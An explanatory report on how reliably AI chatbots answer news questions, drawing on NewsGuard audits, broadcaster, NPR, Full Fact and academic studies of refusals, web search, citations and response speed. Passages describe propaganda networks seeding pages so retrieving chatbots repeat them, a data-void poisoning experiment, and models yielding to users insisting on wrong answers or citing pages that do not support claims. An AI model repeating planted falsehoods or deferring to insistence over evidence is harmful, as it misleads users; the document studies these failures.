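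Results for individual chatbots show that their responses also changed on the kinds of prompts they already answered. The Decoder reported that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so it had declined no prompts. A year later, it repeated false claims in 14 of its 30 responses (47%). Those 14 responses account for more than a quarter of the total rise in false answers.

If Perplexity is left out, the share of new answers that were false falls from 55% to 40%, on the same assumption as before. The other nine chatbots gave about 54 false responses and declined about 93 prompts in 2024. In 2025, they gave 91 false responses and declined none. Their error rate among answers rose only from about 31% to 34%.

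Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims 37% of the time in both years, and Claude's rate stayed at 10%. If either had declined any prompts in 2024, it stopped doing so without repeating more false claims overall. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%. These percentages are based on small numbers of responses. Claude's 10% represents three responses, and one more would have raised it to 13%.

### The months in between

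NewsGuard ran the same kind of audit most months, which allows a better test than comparing two Augusts. In the first round, in July 2024, NewsGuard (2024) counted 90 false responses, 88 non-responses and 122 debunks. Later editions of the monitor cover September to December 2024, and March and April 2025. Talbot and Olson (2025) provide a full report for June 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*, and NewsGuard published a summary for July. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

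| Round | False | Declined | Debunked | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
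| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The table has no entry for February 2025. It leaves out January 2025, when NewsGuard tested in seven languages, and May 2025, when NewsGuard used only claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The rounds from March to July 2025 include an eleventh chatbot, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

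August 2024 ties with September for the lowest false rate in the table, so starting there makes later months look worse by comparison. Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 reverses the result. The share of prompts the chatbots declined fell from 29% to 5%, while false claims fell from 30% to 20% and the error rate among answers halved.

The false rate peaked at 40% in December 2024, when chatbots were still declining 22% of prompts. The month before, they declined slightly fewer prompts and repeated far fewer false claims. From July to August 2025, the false rate rose by 15 percentage points, while the share of declined prompts fell by only 5. Even if all the newly answered prompts had produced falsehoods, they would explain only a third of the increase.

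Across all eleven rounds, the correlation between the share declined and the share false is about −0.2. This is weak, though in the direction NewsGuard describes, and with so few rounds it could easily be due to chance.

Averaging the rounds smooths out some of the jumps between them. In the six rounds from 2024, the chatbots repeated false claims 26.3% of the time, declined to answer 23.6% and debunked the claims 50.1%. In the five from 2025, the figures were 28.5%, 8.1% and 63.4%. Declines fell by 15.5 percentage points, while debunks rose by about 13 and false answers by about 2. The share of answers that were false fell slightly, from 34% to 31%. On these averages, the 2024 mix would be better only if a false answer did more than about six times as much harm as a debunk does good.

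So the audits don't show that chatbots got worse at news overall. The chatbots repeated slightly more false claims in total but corrected many more. NewsGuard could still be right about the mechanism, because the underlying models probably improved over the same period. If developers had kept the old caution with the better models, the chatbots might have repeated fewer false claims than in either year. The audits can't show whether this is true, because both the models and the claims changed between rounds.

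*Columbia Journalism Review*'s *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* tested how well AI search tools cite news articles. The paid products Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also had higher error rates, mainly because they gave definite wrong answers where the free versions declined to answer. Both versions got the same questions, so changing news can't explain the difference. The paid and free versions may differ in other ways, but this is better evidence for a trade-off than the comparison of the two Augusts.

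### What ten claims can and can't show

Each round tests ten claims, so each claim accounts for a tenth of the results. Replacing a claim that no chatbot repeats with one that every chatbot repeats would raise the false rate by ten percentage points. The 300 responses provide much less information than answers to 300 independent questions would, because ten chatbots answering three versions of the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

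Talbot and Olson describe a claim that was especially hard to get right. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users posted a flight-tracking screenshot that supposedly showed a Chinese military cargo plane entering Iran. The flight-tracking company and the airline denied it, but *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had already run the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked the eleven chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. A cautious reader who trusted established newspapers might well have believed it too.

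The mix of claims can also change how the chatbots rank. One false claim in August 2025 was that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder listed six chatbots that repeated it, including Claude, which repeated false claims least often of the ten overall. ChatGPT wasn't on the list, though it repeated false claims four times as often as Claude overall.

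NewsGuard often attributes a good or bad month to the news. It credited the low fail rate of September 2024 partly to high-profile claims that fact-checkers had already widely debunked. It blamed the war and other breaking stories for June 2025's poor result, and said July's improvement might reflect a quieter month. These explanations are plausible, but they also apply to August 2024 and August 2025. If a month's news can raise or lower the false rate by several points, the difference between the two Augusts reflects changes in the claims as well as in the chatbots.

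In the EBU's study, results varied more by question than by assistant. Leaving aside problems with sources, reviewers found significant issues in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", 47% of those about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake, and 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The four assistants differed very little on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. Scores on a test that draws ten new questions each time will therefore vary a lot even if the products stay the same.

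NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in these results. It licenses its catalogue of false claims to AI companies and sells them custom testing, which it says reduces failures by two-thirds or more. The same page calls a chatbot that avoids news questions an "incomplete product", which seems to conflict with the later warning about lost caution. The two positions are compatible if the aim is for chatbots to debunk every false claim, which is the service NewsGuard sells. This commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and NewsGuard publishes its scoring rules. But the company chooses the claims, marks the answers and writes the headline, so results from people with different interests are useful.

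### Fewer refusals and fewer problems in the broadcasters' study

The EBU and the BBC published their study in October 2025. It used everyday questions instead of planted falsehoods. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The core questions were chosen from ones audiences had asked. Each broadcaster began every question by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

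Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added to the broadcaster's reporting. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, said reviewers didn't know which assistant had written each answer. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%.

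The chatbots would have avoided some of the errors by declining to answer. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. A BBC reviewer complained that Gemini couldn't give a simple "we don't know" and offered explanation instead.

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU cites NewsGuard's explanation, apparently with approval, and takes the drop as a sign that assistants are more willing to answer whether or not they can answer well.

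The 45% figure covers many countries and languages, so it can't be compared with the first study, which only the BBC carried out. But the BBC's own results improved between the two rounds. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. Problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, failures to separate opinion from fact from 12% to 3%, and accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. With samples this size, chance alone could explain the change in accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain the drop from 51% to 37%.

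Several things changed between the rounds besides the assistants' willingness to answer. The BBC collected the first answers in December 2024 and the second about six months later, using different questions and slightly different definitions. It used ChatGPT Enterprise and the Pro versions of Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, but free versions of all the assistants in the second. If free products do worse, the real improvement was larger than the figures suggest, but *Columbia Journalism Review*'s results for paid chatbots are a reason to be careful about assuming that.

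Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the BBC's first round and none in the second. Between the rounds, the share of its answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, the biggest improvement of the four assistants. If answering more questions made an assistant less accurate, we'd expect to see that in Gemini. ChatGPT and Perplexity, which had hardly refused any questions in the first round, showed no improvement in accuracy.

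There were too few refusals for a trade-off to matter much, so this doesn't refute the idea of one. If the assistants had answered all 13 refused questions in the first round and got every one wrong, the share of answers with significant issues would have gone from 51% to about 53%. The study does show that other changes to a product can easily outweigh the effect of a small drop in refusals. It is also somewhat reassuring that the broadcasters had little reason to look for progress, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism and the report calls on regulators to act.

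### Results from 2026

NewsGuard's audits became quarterly in 2026. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots, tested on ten claims, repeated false ones "more than 28%" of the time. A later NewsGuard announcement promoting a product that shows its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini gives the figure as 28.79%. This is below the 35% of August 2025 and almost the same as in April and June that year. The published figures don't include how often the chatbots declined to answer. If they still answered every prompt, their error rate among answers fell from 35% to 29%.

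NewsGuard repeated the test in May with the same eleven chatbots. The public page for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) lists the products and the number of claims but not the results, which are in a report that readers have to request.

The American broadcaster NPR ran the most informative recent test with NewsGuard in July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes how NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one, then put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots pointed out the mistake.

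NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. It called a response muddled if it did only some of these. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did that well with an ordinary search engine.

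Most of the difference between NPR's three-quarters and the 65% of August 2025 may come from the choice of products and prompts. NPR left out Perplexity and Inflection's Pi, which had the two highest false rates in 2025, and it didn't use malign prompts. The Decoder's account of the 2025 audit gives individual scores for five of NPR's six chatbots, and together those five had already debunked 71% of claims, even with malign prompts included. NPR's result is better evidence that popular chatbots can answer nearly everything and usually get these stories right than that they improved during the year.

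NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, which NewsGuard's regular audits don't do. It counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though the standard was fairly generous to search. One accurate link anywhere on the page was enough to pass, but a user would still have to find it and believe it. A chatbot that declined to answer might therefore have left users worse off if they turned to a search engine instead.

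The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. They debunked the stories more often than not, but failed completely more often than the links below them did. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and debunked most of the stories. Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and were also less reliable, failing to debunk the stories most of the time, although that result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

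A Google spokesperson objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first point is partly right about the debunk rate, because NPR counted muddled answers as failures. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI wrongly attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*. It added only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. That would have been useful to readers who got that far, but many wouldn't. The first point doesn't affect the comparison with search links, where NPR counted only responses that didn't challenge the story at all.

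Google is probably right that few people ask about these particular stories, which limits how well the test can measure how many users see false answers. The failures still matter, because people who do ask have often just come across the false story and want to check it. DuckDuckGo, whose summaries scored between Google's and Bing's, made a similar complaint and said that it continuously fixes answers that users flag. Microsoft responded by reducing coverage, and the questions that NPR reported to it as failures no longer produce a summary.

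## Does live web search make answers more reliable?

Live search makes answers about recent events much more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study described earlier, tested chatbots on same-day BBC stories. Those tested both ways answered 89% to 97% of the questions correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it. Yet NewsGuard blames live search for some of the false claims chatbots repeat. Both can be true because search removes one cause of error, out-of-date knowledge, but adds several others.

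### How a search can go wrong

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he lives in Cardiff and asks whether he has to pay for his prescription. Prescriptions are free in Wales, while many patients in England pay a charge. To answer from the web, the chatbot goes through six steps, and it can make a different mistake at each one.

1. The model decides whether to search. If it relies on memory, it may give a rule that has since changed.
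2. It writes a query. If it leaves out "Wales", most of the results will be about England.
3. A search engine ranks the pages. It may put an old news story above the Welsh government's own page.
4. The model reads some of the results. It may never open the right page, or it may open it and miss the sentence that matters.
5. It composes an answer. It may merge the Welsh and English rules into one, or drop a condition.
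6. It adds citations. It may link to a page that doesn't support what it has written.

Most of the errors in the Stanford experiment came from failing to find the right page. Six chatbots each answered 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026 and got 11.9% of them wrong. For every hundred questions, they made about 4.6 errors because the search found nothing useful and 3.9 because they used a page on the right topic that gave different details. They made about one error per hundred by relying on built-in information over what the search had found, and only 0.4 by misreading the right page. The exact split is uncertain because three language models assigned these labels, and all three agreed on just 55% of the errors. But search problems account for over 70% of the total, so they would still be the largest group even if a fair number of labels were wrong.

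Some of these answers were marked wrong because sources disagree. One BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but English-language maritime reports put the figure at 10% to 12%. A chatbot that gave the English figure was marked wrong, though a reader might consider its answer reasonable. Mismatches like this help explain why all six chatbots did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. On Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

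### What search fixes

Search mainly fixes outdated knowledge. The training data of all six models ended before the test began, so without search they had to infer what had probably happened. They still scored well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, probably because background knowledge often made one option look more likely. The multiple-choice format therefore raises all the scores above what they would be in ordinary use. When Suzgun and colleagues gave the chatbots one day's questions in both formats, accuracy was 87% with the options and about 70% without them. BBC stories are also easy to find online, so questions about less widely covered subjects, such as a parish council, would be harder.

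The test also gave no credit for declining to answer. A cautious product without search would have declined most questions about the day's news, so adding search makes it give some wrong answers along with many right ones.

A chatbot with search can still give an outdated answer if the model doesn't detect that its information may be out of date. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested several leading chatbots for timeliness and consistency in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics like voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

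The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Several also gave a single rule for the whole UK when its four nations have different rules, as in the prescription example. These errors matter most to people checking what they are entitled to, because an outdated answer can cost them money.

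Full Fact also found a handful of clearly inconsistent answers. Live search can cause inconsistency even if the model stays the same, because search results change from day to day and the model may word its query differently each time. Most of the tests of search tools ask each question only once, so they can't detect this.

### Having the right page isn't enough

A developer might try to fix the early steps by giving the model more results or ranking them better. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tried both in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, using search agents, models that can search repeatedly and open pages before they answer. The agents, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron, searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents in which people had marked the pages containing the answers.

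In the first test, each conversation began with a wrong guess, and the agents then searched for answers to 100 questions. Returning 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of marked pages they found by 8.6 percentage points. Their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points.

The researchers then put a page with the answer at the top of the first search results. They tested each agent on about 25 questions, with and without an earlier wrong answer in the conversation. The agents opened a page that settled the question in only 36% to 46% of runs. Accuracy improved by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

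Putting the key passage directly into the conversation worked better, raising accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron compared with a passage that didn't settle the question. Nemotron gained less partly because it often didn't stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it used all 20 search rounds and returned no answer, even though it had the passage from the start. The samples are small, but they show why developers may overestimate how much users benefit if they only measure whether the right page appears in the results.

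In a larger experiment without search tools, the same researchers tested whether a model gives up its own wrong answer when given the evidence. They asked four open models, which anyone can download, to answer questions from memory. They then put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation and supplied passages, varying how much evidence they contained and how confidently the wrong answer was worded. They tested 26,665 combinations on 709 questions.

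When the passages contained the right answer, a confident wrong answer earlier in the conversation lowered accuracy by at most two points for three of the models. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%, and to 40% when the user insisted that the wrong answer was right and asked for confirmation. The same insistence lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss from 95% to 82%, and the model declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. A user who doubts an answer may therefore do better to ask again in a new conversation than to argue for a particular answer in the old one.

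### Weak documents and the decision to decline

Retrieval can also make a model answer when it would otherwise have declined. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. It defines a set of documents as sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the documents add that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, they become sufficient.

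The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label documents as sufficient or not, after checking that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested models with and without retrieved documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of questions without the documents and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

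Retrieval is meant to cause some of this drop, since the documents often contained the answer, and the models' overall performance improved. But when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini had answered nothing without documents, so some extra errors were to be expected once it began giving useful answers.

A developer could make the model decline whenever its documents are insufficient, but this would lose many correct answers, because the models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly through memory, inference or luck. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, and the system declined when the combined score was below a threshold. This increased the share of correct answers among those the system gave by 2% to 10%. It is another way to lower the risk-coverage curve without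 giving the model more knowledge.

Those models date from 2024, and some newer ones are better at recognising weak evidence. The experiment by Pagadala and colleagues included passages that were only on the right topic, passages that contained part of the evidence but not the answer, and passages that contained the answer. The table shows how often each model declined to answer, averaged over runs with and without an earlier wrong answer.

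| Model | On topic only | Part of the evidence | Contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Three of the four models often declined to answer when the passages didn't settle the question, but they declined less often when the passages came closer to the answer without stating it. Some of those extra answers were presumably right, because partial evidence can support a good inference. But pages that come close to the answer without stating it are also the kind that misled chatbots in the Stanford experiment. Nemotron almost never declined, so its answers would need a separate check.

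We can't tell from these figures whether weak documents are worse than no documents, because the researchers selected only questions that each model had already answered wrongly from memory. This leaves out all the questions the model would have declined to answer.

### When false claims reach the web first

A chatbot can retrieve the right answer only if someone has published it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a data void as a topic on which searches return few results from legitimate sources. Breaking news creates these voids because a rumour can spread in minutes, while reporters need hours to check it. A chatbot that searches during those hours may find only the rumour.

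From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters put a neutral question about each false claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models shortly before publishing their fact check of it. In an August analysis, Full Fact counted 39 major errors over the first five months, many of them about pictures and videos. Grok and ChatGPT both said a video of a fire near Glasgow Central station showed Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also mistook a video game clip for real footage of Israel's missile defences. A text search is little help with a new image if nobody has yet written about where it came from.

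The reporters asked the models again after publishing. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real corrected its answer, and models often cited Full Fact's articles when changing their answers. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor.

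OpenAI and Google objected to the test. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used its developer interface, not the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The links matter because a model that can't open one has to guess what the picture shows. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered before they appeared. The 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked.

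Propagandists can exploit data voids. According to The Decoder, the Pravda network consists of about 150 Moscow-based sites that flood the internet with disinformation for AI systems to pick up. Invented stories with distinctive names are especially useful to propagandists. The national security site Lawfare gives the example of false claims that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, bought a superyacht called "My Legacy" with stolen aid. Few reliable outlets have reason to write about that yacht, so a search for its name and his is likely to return the false story.

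Blocking propaganda sites doesn't always keep their content out of chatbot answers. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. In *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported researchers' warnings that chatbots still cite outlets under EU sanctions.

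Researchers disagree about how much this seeding achieves. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and found that they repeated the stories in a third of their answers. infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small audit published in a Harvard journal, found that chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of responses. They referred to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The audit attributed the failures to a shortage of reliable pages and found little sign that the seeding had worked.

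NewsGuard's figure is higher partly because NewsGuard included its usual malign prompts and chose stories that the network was known to spread. The two explanations for the failures also overlap, since a planted page has the most influence when few other pages cover the same topic. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment based on this idea. The researchers invented harmless stories, looked for ones where a model searched and reported finding little or nothing, and then planted their own content about them. A model that correctly reports finding nothing could later repeat a planted page.

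According to NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, similarly found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. One result from NPR's own test with NewsGuard fits this finding. When Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a false story, it was more likely to cite state-aligned sources than when it succeeded. This doesn't prove that the sources caused the failures, because the stories that state media cover may also be stories that few other outlets cover.

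Publishing fact checks should help if the problem is a shortage of reliable pages. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four models on 63 fabrications from known influence operations. The models correctly rejected 93% of those a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to pick prominent stories, which also get more ordinary news coverage, so the fact checks may not explain the whole difference. The study's exploratory analysis suggests that fact checks worked mainly through the models' training data, which would be too slow to help on the day a story breaks.

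A chatbot with search can use a fact check much sooner than one without it, and chatbots do seem to look for fact checks. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that four assistants relied heavily on fact-checking sites and that most of the sources they cited were credible. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test that guaranteed models the right evidence. Researchers gave them summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and asked them to judge claims that PolitiFact had rated. The best setup scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that weights each type of verdict equally, up from 0.27 without the summaries. The summaries nearly gave away the answers, so this score is an upper limit on what better retrieval could achieve on such claims. It doesn't measure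 how a chatbot would do on a claim that nobody has checked.

### What a citation is worth

Citations should let users catch many of these mistakes, but only if the links are accurate. Early AI search tools were bad at providing accurate links. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported the full results of the test that compared free and paid chatbots. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

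When asked to match excerpts to articles, the tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited links that led to error pages. Few people use a chatbot this way, and the researchers ran each query only once, but ordinary search did the task easily.

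A broken link is easier to spot than a real page that doesn't say what the answer claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a much newer study, shows that this second problem is still common in Google's AI summaries. The researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending searches between March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. A language model then split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages its summary cited.

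The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, at least in broad terms. Most of the other 11.0% did not appear on any cited page. Cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims and disagreed with each other about another 1.4%. One summary said that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but the source explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Summaries averaged about 13 claims each, which works out to more than one unsupported claim per summary and about one contradicted claim for every three summaries.

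An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. One summary said that the ticket site AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival, which may be true even though no cited page mentions AXS. Some of the missing support may also have been on social media pages, which the researchers left out, including those on YouTube and Facebook, two of the sites Google cited most. Google told NPR that its summaries sometimes combine information from several pages. The researchers partly accounted for this by checking each claim against all the cited pages they could read and accepting support that a reader would have to infer.

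Better sources wouldn't solve this problem. The sites that the summaries cited averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary links on the same results pages. But Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality had little to do with whether the summary reported it accurately. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, describes a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction.

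### Which questions benefit from search

Search is most likely to reduce errors when the answer has changed since the model's training and reliable pages already state it, as with last night's football score or the current price of a passport. It also helps with older false stories once fact-checkers have debunked them. The evidence for this is fairly direct, because Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on the same kind of news questions with search on and off.

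Live web search is most likely to add errors when reliable pages are missing or hard to find, such as in the first hours after an attack, or when a viral video has no known origin or only propaganda sites have covered a scandal. Questions about local details in a language that search engines index poorly carry a similar risk. The evidence is less direct, because most tests of false stories kept search on throughout. We can see that chatbots repeated falsehoods they found online, but not how many they would have produced from memory. The increase in errors should be largest for products that used to decline such questions, since products that guessed were already making some errors.

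For stable facts that a model knows well, such as the boiling point of water, search can correct few errors and may introduce new ones through a bad page or a careless summary. A developer could reasonably skip search for these facts if the model can identify which facts are stable. The answer to the Cardiff prescription question depends on where the user lives and could change with the next budget, even though it sounds like a stable fact.

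## What does a faster or shorter answer cost in accuracy?

A developer can make replies faster by cutting steps such as web search. The effect on accuracy depends mostly on the question. Models given little time get many more multi-step problems wrong, while on factual questions extra time usually helps less and stops helping sooner. Extra time also doesn't reliably help models identify questions that have no answer, and some training for longer reasoning has made them worse at this.

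### Where the time goes

A model's output consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This includes any reasoning before the answer, which the user usually can't see. Ignoring network delays, the time to a complete answer is roughly

(reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ tokens per second + time for searches and checks

Suppose a model generates 100 tokens per second and produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer. If it runs no searches, the user waits 22 seconds. Halving the length of the answer saves one second, while cutting the reasoning to 500 tokens saves 15. A smaller model usually generates more tokens per second, because each token takes less computation, but it tends to store less knowledge.

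Developers let users adjust several parts of this sum. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has five reasoning levels, and *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes a Fast mode in the coding tool Codex that generates tokens 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the price. That would cut the 22 seconds to about 15. If the model writes the same tokens, only sooner, the answer costs more money but is no less accurate. Settings with similar names can work differently. In the tests that accompany OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), the Instant setting of ChatGPT's new voice model uses one version of GPT-5.5, while Medium and High use another that reasons for longer.

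A router makes this choice for the user by sending easy requests to a fast, cheap model and hard ones to a slower model. In a hypothetical set of 80 easy and 20 hard questions, both models get 95% of the easy ones right, but the fast model gets 40% of the hard ones right and the slow model gets 80%. The fast model takes 1 second per question and the slow one takes 20.

| Who answers | Right | Average wait |
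|---|---|---|
| Fast model only | 84 | 1 second |
| Slow model only | 92 | 20 seconds |
| Router that sorts perfectly | 92 | 4.8 seconds |
| Router that misses half the hard questions | 88 | 2.9 seconds |

The perfect router saves three-quarters of the time without losing any right answers. The imperfect one is faster still but loses four right answers, all on hard questions that it misclassified as easy. A router could easily make the same mistake with the Cardiff prescription question, which is short and sounds simple. The user would have no way to tell that the question had gone to the weaker model.

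### What each extra second buys

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, ran GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort on the same 2,931 questions. It began answering after an average of 4.5 seconds at low effort and 35.9 seconds at high effort. The table shows the share of questions it answered correctly. The rest were wrong or unanswered.

| Type of question | Low effort | High effort | Change |
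|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 74.8% | 63.5% | −11.3 |
| Hard web research | 12.3% | 16.4% | +4.1 |
| Graduate science | 42.2% | 50.3% | +8.1 |
| Long documents | 80.8% | 90.5% | +9.7 |
| Short factual questions | 48.3% | 49.5% | +1.2 |
| Average | 51.7% | 54.0% | +2.3 |

High effort added about 31 seconds per question and 2.3 points to the average score, or about 14 seconds per extra point. Over 100 questions, the user would wait an extra 52 minutes and get about eight more right answers if they were science questions, or about one more if they were short factual questions. These figures are rough because Lin and colleagues give only one average time for each setting, and some types of question probably take longer.

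GPT-5 did worse on the maths problems at high effort, solving about 86 of the 115 at low effort and 73 at high effort. Chance could account for much of the difference, but a developer who assumed that the higher setting was always more accurate would have been wrong on this test.

Results on the AA-Omniscience test of factual recall suggest that extra reasoning improves accuracy mainly at the lower effort settings. Artificial Analysis recorded an accuracy of 47.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview at its low setting and 55.9% at high. Near the top of the range, more effort adds little. GPT-5.5 scored 56% at high and 57% at its highest setting, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67% and 68% at its top two. On the net score, which subtracts wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra got 44 at high effort and 43 at the level above. The accuracy figures don't show whether the extra right answers replaced wrong answers or questions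 the model had declined, so we can't tell from them how many errors the extra reasoning prevented.

### Voice assistants

People can tolerate a 20-second pause on a screen but not on the phone. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* notes that live conversation benefits from delays under half a second. Many people could be affected, as OpenAI reports that more than 150 million a week talk to ChatGPT through features like voice and dictation.

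In 2025, making voice assistants respond quickly seemed to remove most of their reasoning ability. When Lin and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-realtime spoken questions, it got 6.1% of the maths problems right and 11.3% overall, compared with 54.0% for the best text model. No voice system that started speaking within 1.5 seconds scored above 11%. Lin and colleagues suggest voice models score lower because they have to commit to their words as they speak, while a text model can revise its reasoning before the user sees anything.

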